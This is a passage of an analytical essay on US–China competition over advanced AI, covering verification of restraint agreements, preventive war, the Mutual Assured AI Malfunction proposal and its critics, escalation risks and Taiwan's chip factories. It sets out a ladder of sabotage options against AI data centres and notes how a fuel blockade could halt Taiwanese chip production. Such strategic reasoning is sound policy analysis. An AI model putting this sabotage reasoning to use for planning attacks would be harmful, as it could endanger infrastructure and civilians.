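Even imperfect inspections could make restraint worthwhile. Without them, no amount of trust is enough when q is 0.1 in the first table. Suppose a country that secretly races has a probability d of being caught early enough for its rival to start racing too, which would leave both with 1 point. Cheating a rival that keeps its promise is then worth d + 4.5(1 − d) points. This is less than the 4 points from mutual restraint if d exceeds one in seven, so verification turns the prisoner's dilemma into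 a trust dilemma. With an even chance of being caught, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 29 per cent likely to do the same.

These numbers also depend on how much winning is worth. If winning alone were worth 10, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 62.5 per cent to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors visited every month and had a 20 per cent chance of noticing a secret project each time. They would catch a six-month project 74 per cent of the time, which would be enough. But if self-improving AI shortened the project to two months, they would catch it only 36 per cent of the time.

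An agreement would be easiest to verify before AI research speeds up, but at that stage many officials still doubt that they need one. Later, inspectors might discover a secret project too late for the other country to catch up. That country could then accept defeat or try to sabotage the project. The proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the threat of such sabotage.

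## Sabotage and preventive war

A country that expects to lose the race permanently has a reason to attack its rival while it still can. Political scientists call such an attack preventive, because the attacker would rather fight now than later, when its rival will be stronger. An attack is pre-emptive if the attacker thinks its enemy is about to strike. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

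### Why a promise would not reassure the follower

The country leading in AI could promise never to misuse its future strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise. Suppose the United States and China dispute something worth 100 points. Today each has an even chance of winning a war in which each would suffer 10 points of damage, so each can expect 40 points from fighting. If American AI later cut China's chance of winning to 10 per cent, China could expect zero points from fighting, and the United States could demand all 100.

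A permanent deal that gave China 45 points and the United States 55 would be better for both than a war today. But Washington would have no reason to honour the deal once its AI was ready, and Beijing knows this. James Fearon described this commitment problem in a 1995 article on the causes of war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) apply similar reasoning to superintelligence. They write that American promises to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

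Chinese leaders cannot be sure that American AI will become so powerful. Let b be the probability they assign to it. Waiting leaves China with nothing if American AI does become that powerful and with an equal share of 50 points if it does not, so waiting is worth 50 × (1 − b) points. A war now is worth 50 points minus China's losses from the war. Sabotage is also worth 50 points minus the losses it brings China, if it stops the American project and keeps the two countries equal.

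| China's option | Cost to China | Value | China gains by acting if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| A limited war | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| A war that could turn nuclear | 45 | 5 | 90% |

This calculation does not depend on what American AI can actually do, so Chinese leaders who put b at 30 per cent would have a reason to attack even if all five premises of the race argument were false. On these figures, sabotage is also a more likely danger than a major war. Nuclear weapons make war a bad choice even for very frightened leaders, but an attack that would do the attacker little harm and might stay secret can tempt leaders who are only a little worried. Mueller likewise expects major wars to remain the easiest to deter.

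The historical record is mixed. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a country that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have lived with each other's nuclear weapons ever since.

### Why Fearon thinks the fear is mistaken

Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power and concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first does not justify pre-emptive attacks or an intensive arms race. He thinks b in the example should be very low.

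Fearon also objects to how people reach high estimates. If we assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, we can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He therefore prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict the route of an attack if the general chose it by tossing a coin in private.

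He thinks AI could even discourage war a little, because if both sides feared that hackers had got into their systems, neither could be confident that a complicated operation would work. He thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

But leaders may not share Fearon's judgement, and Mueller argues that their beliefs matter more for stability than the true state of the technology. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns in the same collection that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

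Mueller gives several reasons why China might not attack even if it expected the United States to build AGI first. Chinese leaders might be content to copy American research and put it to better use, in which case sabotage would destroy what they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. Separately, the country in the lead could itself attack to stop others from catching up.

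He advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. Washington would find this hard, because AI companies attract investors by making large claims.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is meant to turn the temptation to strike into a reason for restraint. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper was published.

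One argument for stopping a rival's AI project is that the project is dangerous whether or not the rival can control the result. If an American project reached superintelligence by letting AI do all the research, and Washington kept control of the AI, Washington could dominate China. If Washington lost control, the AI would threaten China along with everyone else. Beijing could therefore decide to stop the project without knowing which would happen.

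Beijing could not rely on American caution either. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or higher risk of losing control.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a rival could stop a project fairly easily, because frontier AI needs huge, visible data centres and most companies protect their secrets poorly. Putting a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage it during construction. A government that expects sabotage should therefore see little point in a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position,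 whether or not their leaders realise it.

A country that wanted to stop its rival could choose from a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. spying on the rival's AI laboratories;
2. covert sabotage, which slows or spoils a project without revealing that anyone has interfered;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply;
4. physical strikes on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

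Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, but they accept that keeping the arrangement stable would take effort. Both governments would have to know the escalation ladder and that the other was willing to climb it, so that neither mistook sabotage of an AI project for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues say neither government should try to make its data centres invulnerable, because the threat of sabotage would then stop working. They also recommend that companies build large data centres far from cities and that governments keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes.

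The two governments would also need a way to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an idea they call speculative, in which an AI would inspect a data centre and report only whether it complied with the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the AI.

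MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that countries threatened with sabotage would accept inspections to avoid it, and that the inspections would make proper agreements possible.

### Knowing when to act

Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns how a government would know when to carry out sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

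If dangerous projects were rare, even good spies could raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the rival has a 5 per cent chance of starting such a project in a given year, and that spies would detect it 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about 32 per cent of their alarms would be real. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 83 per cent would be real.

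Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes plans for inspections. They are right that the problem would exist without MAIM. But governments have not agreed to inspections, and a government that adopted MAIM's threats before they did would have to act on less reliable warnings.

Other critics say that MAIM has no clear red line. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, one of the first detailed responses to MAIM, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Mazarr repeats this objection later in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields.

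Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI that does research and development with no human involvement is a red line. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague, but argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be.

This line would be difficult to use because companies such as Anthropic are automating their research gradually. A rival that waited until AI did all the research might act too late, but if it acted when AI did half, it would be attacking a company whose staff still directed much of the work. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that the final stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that inspections would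 let governments choose an earlier line if necessary.

### Whether sabotage would work

The RAND researchers also doubt that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr writes that either one would need nuclear weapons to hit the hundreds of sites that support the other's AI industry. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American industry already make it hard to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how concentrated the most important work is. A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily, and powerful states could block its supply of chips for months or years. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at one site in Texas, which supports their view. But several American companies have models of similar quality. If China attacked five projects, with an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each, it would have a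 33 per cent chance of stopping them all. An attack on a data centre might also come too late if the model was already complete, because the company could keep copies elsewhere.

Sabotage might only delay a project, and the threat of it might not deter one. As Rehman and colleagues point out, a country that stops its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape attack. Mazarr adds that a country could try to reach superintelligence before its rival struck, and then use it to prevent the strike. The threat of sabotage could therefore encourage countries to work faster and more secretly.

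In response, Hendrycks and Khoja argue more modestly that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to continue its project, because protecting the project would take money and staff away from research. Threats aimed specifically at fully automated research could push that country towards safer methods. If it refused inspections and fortified its data centres, its rivals would at least learn something about its intentions.

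A country that is behind can gain by delaying the leader. If the United States is eight months ahead and an attack delays it by six months, China is only two months behind. The United States would then have a strong reason to sabotage Chinese projects in return, but the threat of retaliation would not necessarily deter China. Mueller compares the exchange to chess, where a losing player may gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

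### The danger of escalation

The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. According to Mazarr, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that countries racing to superintelligence would be tempted to attack one another anyway. They think a ladder of responses known in advance is safer than improvising, and that a limited early attack could warn a rival to stop before anyone considered a larger one.

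This is hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out an attack. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but the victim cannot learn from it who objects or what would satisfy them. The victim might blame the wrong country, or mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage. If the attacker claims responsibility, the message is clearer, but the victim's government comes under pressure to retaliate.

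Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the aggressor is the country that seeks total dominance through superintelligence, so threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. But both governments could claim to be the defender. Beijing could point to Trump's call for technological dominance, and Washington could say that it was only protecting its companies' lead. Such claims may not lead to restraint, since both countries choose sabotage in a mathematical model by Root.

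### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. The analogy fails in several ways.

| Question | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What should the threat prevent? | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| When does a country act on its threat? | After the attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
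| What has to survive or stay vulnerable? | Enough weapons to retaliate must survive, and cities stay vulnerable | AI projects stay vulnerable |
| What does the offender lose? | Its cities | Its AI project, or some months of progress |
| How clear is the trigger? | A nuclear explosion is unmistakable | Spies have to judge how far research has gone |
| Does striking first help? | Hardly, if the victim can still retaliate | Yes, since the purpose is to strike before the project is complete |

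Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace, in his view, depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes the first strike part of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two arrangements differ and say they used the comparison mainly to explain their idea. They consider American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme a closer parallel. But Iran could not do the same to the American nuclear programme, whereas China could attack American data centres. The American efforts also went beyond sabotage, with American bombers striking Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the two countries at war in 2026.

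Mazarr would rather copy what he thinks made nuclear deterrence stable. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also make its own projects harder to destroy by spreading out, hiding and duplicating the important parts. The United States would keep investing in AI and improve its intelligence about China's progress. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

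The two plans conflict over whether to fortify data centres. Fortifying them reduces the reward for attacking, but under MAIM it looks like preparation for a bid to dominate. Mueller notes that a country cannot both protect its data centres as much as possible and reassure its rival by leaving them vulnerable. Protection also costs money and could slow research, so companies may resist it.

The safer plan depends largely on how quickly AI improves. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, the follower has time to catch up and gives up little by promising not to attack. If one project could leap ahead within months, a follower that could not attack its rival's data centres might give in or threaten another target, such as a city.

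### Planning to stop a Chinese project

The same reasoning could lead the United States to attack China. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the proponents of MAIM, describes a scenario in which Beijing has overtaken the American laboratories and is close to recursive self-improvement, and considers how Washington might reasonably respond. CNAS has proposed that the US government rehearse the decision to work out when it might intervene against a Chinese project.

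A rehearsal could show who would have to approve an attack, what evidence they would want and what they would do if China retaliated. It might also show that the available attacks would achieve little. Without a rehearsal, officials might have to settle these questions within days.

Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team held 52 two-hour sessions with policymakers, technologists and others, each based on one of nine imagined AGI crises. The sessions were meant to identify the decisions and plans a government might need, not to predict what it would do. In the sessions that Predd and colleagues describe, participants' advice varied with their beliefs about a first-mover advantage, so designers could build the answer into an exercise through the scenario they write. For example, if they told participants that a Chinese superintelligence would be unbeatable, they would already have made most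 of the argument for attacking.

Planning can also alarm the other side. A plan must be public to deter Beijing, but a public plan may convince it that its projects need protection or that it should strike first. Brundage suggests reducing this danger by letting a group of countries threaten military action only in extreme cases, and only against a project that has broken clearly defined safety and security standards. China would then know what to avoid. The standards would have to apply to American companies too, or Beijing would have little reason to accept them.

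### Taiwan and the supply of chips

Taiwan is where competition over AI could most easily become entangled with an older danger of war. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs. China claims the island, and the United States might fight to defend it.

If China were falling behind in AI, it could hurt the United States more by stopping Taiwan's chip factories than by attacking any single data centre. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15, in line with their shares in May 2025. Suppose also that America's total doubles every year with Taiwanese chips, while China adds 3 units a year from its own factories. Those 3 units are 4 per cent of America's increase in the first year, matching the estimate for Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. After four years, the United States would have 1,200 units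 and China 27, a ratio of 44 to 1. If the Taiwanese factories closed at the start and nothing replaced them, the ratio would be less than 3 to 1.

These figures exaggerate the effect, because factories in the United States and South Korea also make advanced chips. But they show why a leader in Beijing who thought computing power would decide the future might see Taiwan's factories as a target. China could stop production without bombing the factories, because they use a great deal of electricity, Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, and the ship inspections imagined earlier could cut off that fuel. Capturing the factories intact would help China less than it might seem, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers.

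Such an attack would severely damage China's trade and might start a war with the United States. It would also cut off the Taiwanese chips that China itself uses. American export controls weaken this last deterrent, because China loses less from a halt in production if it cannot buy the most advanced chips. The controls protect America's lead, but they may therefore make Taiwan slightly less safe.

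Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more AI chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan. In the long run, this would make an attack on the island a less effective way to hold back American AI. But while the factories were being built, Beijing could see its opportunity shrinking, which is the usual motive for preventive war. Taiwan might also worry that Americans would be less willing to defend it once they no longer needed its chips.

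China wanted control of Taiwan long before anyone used Taiwanese chips for AI, so AI is more likely to affect the timing of a war than to be its only cause. Mueller notes that during a conflict over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on its government or weaken its economy and armed forces. American and Chinese data centres could therefore become targets in a war that began for other reasons, even if neither government believed in superintelligence.
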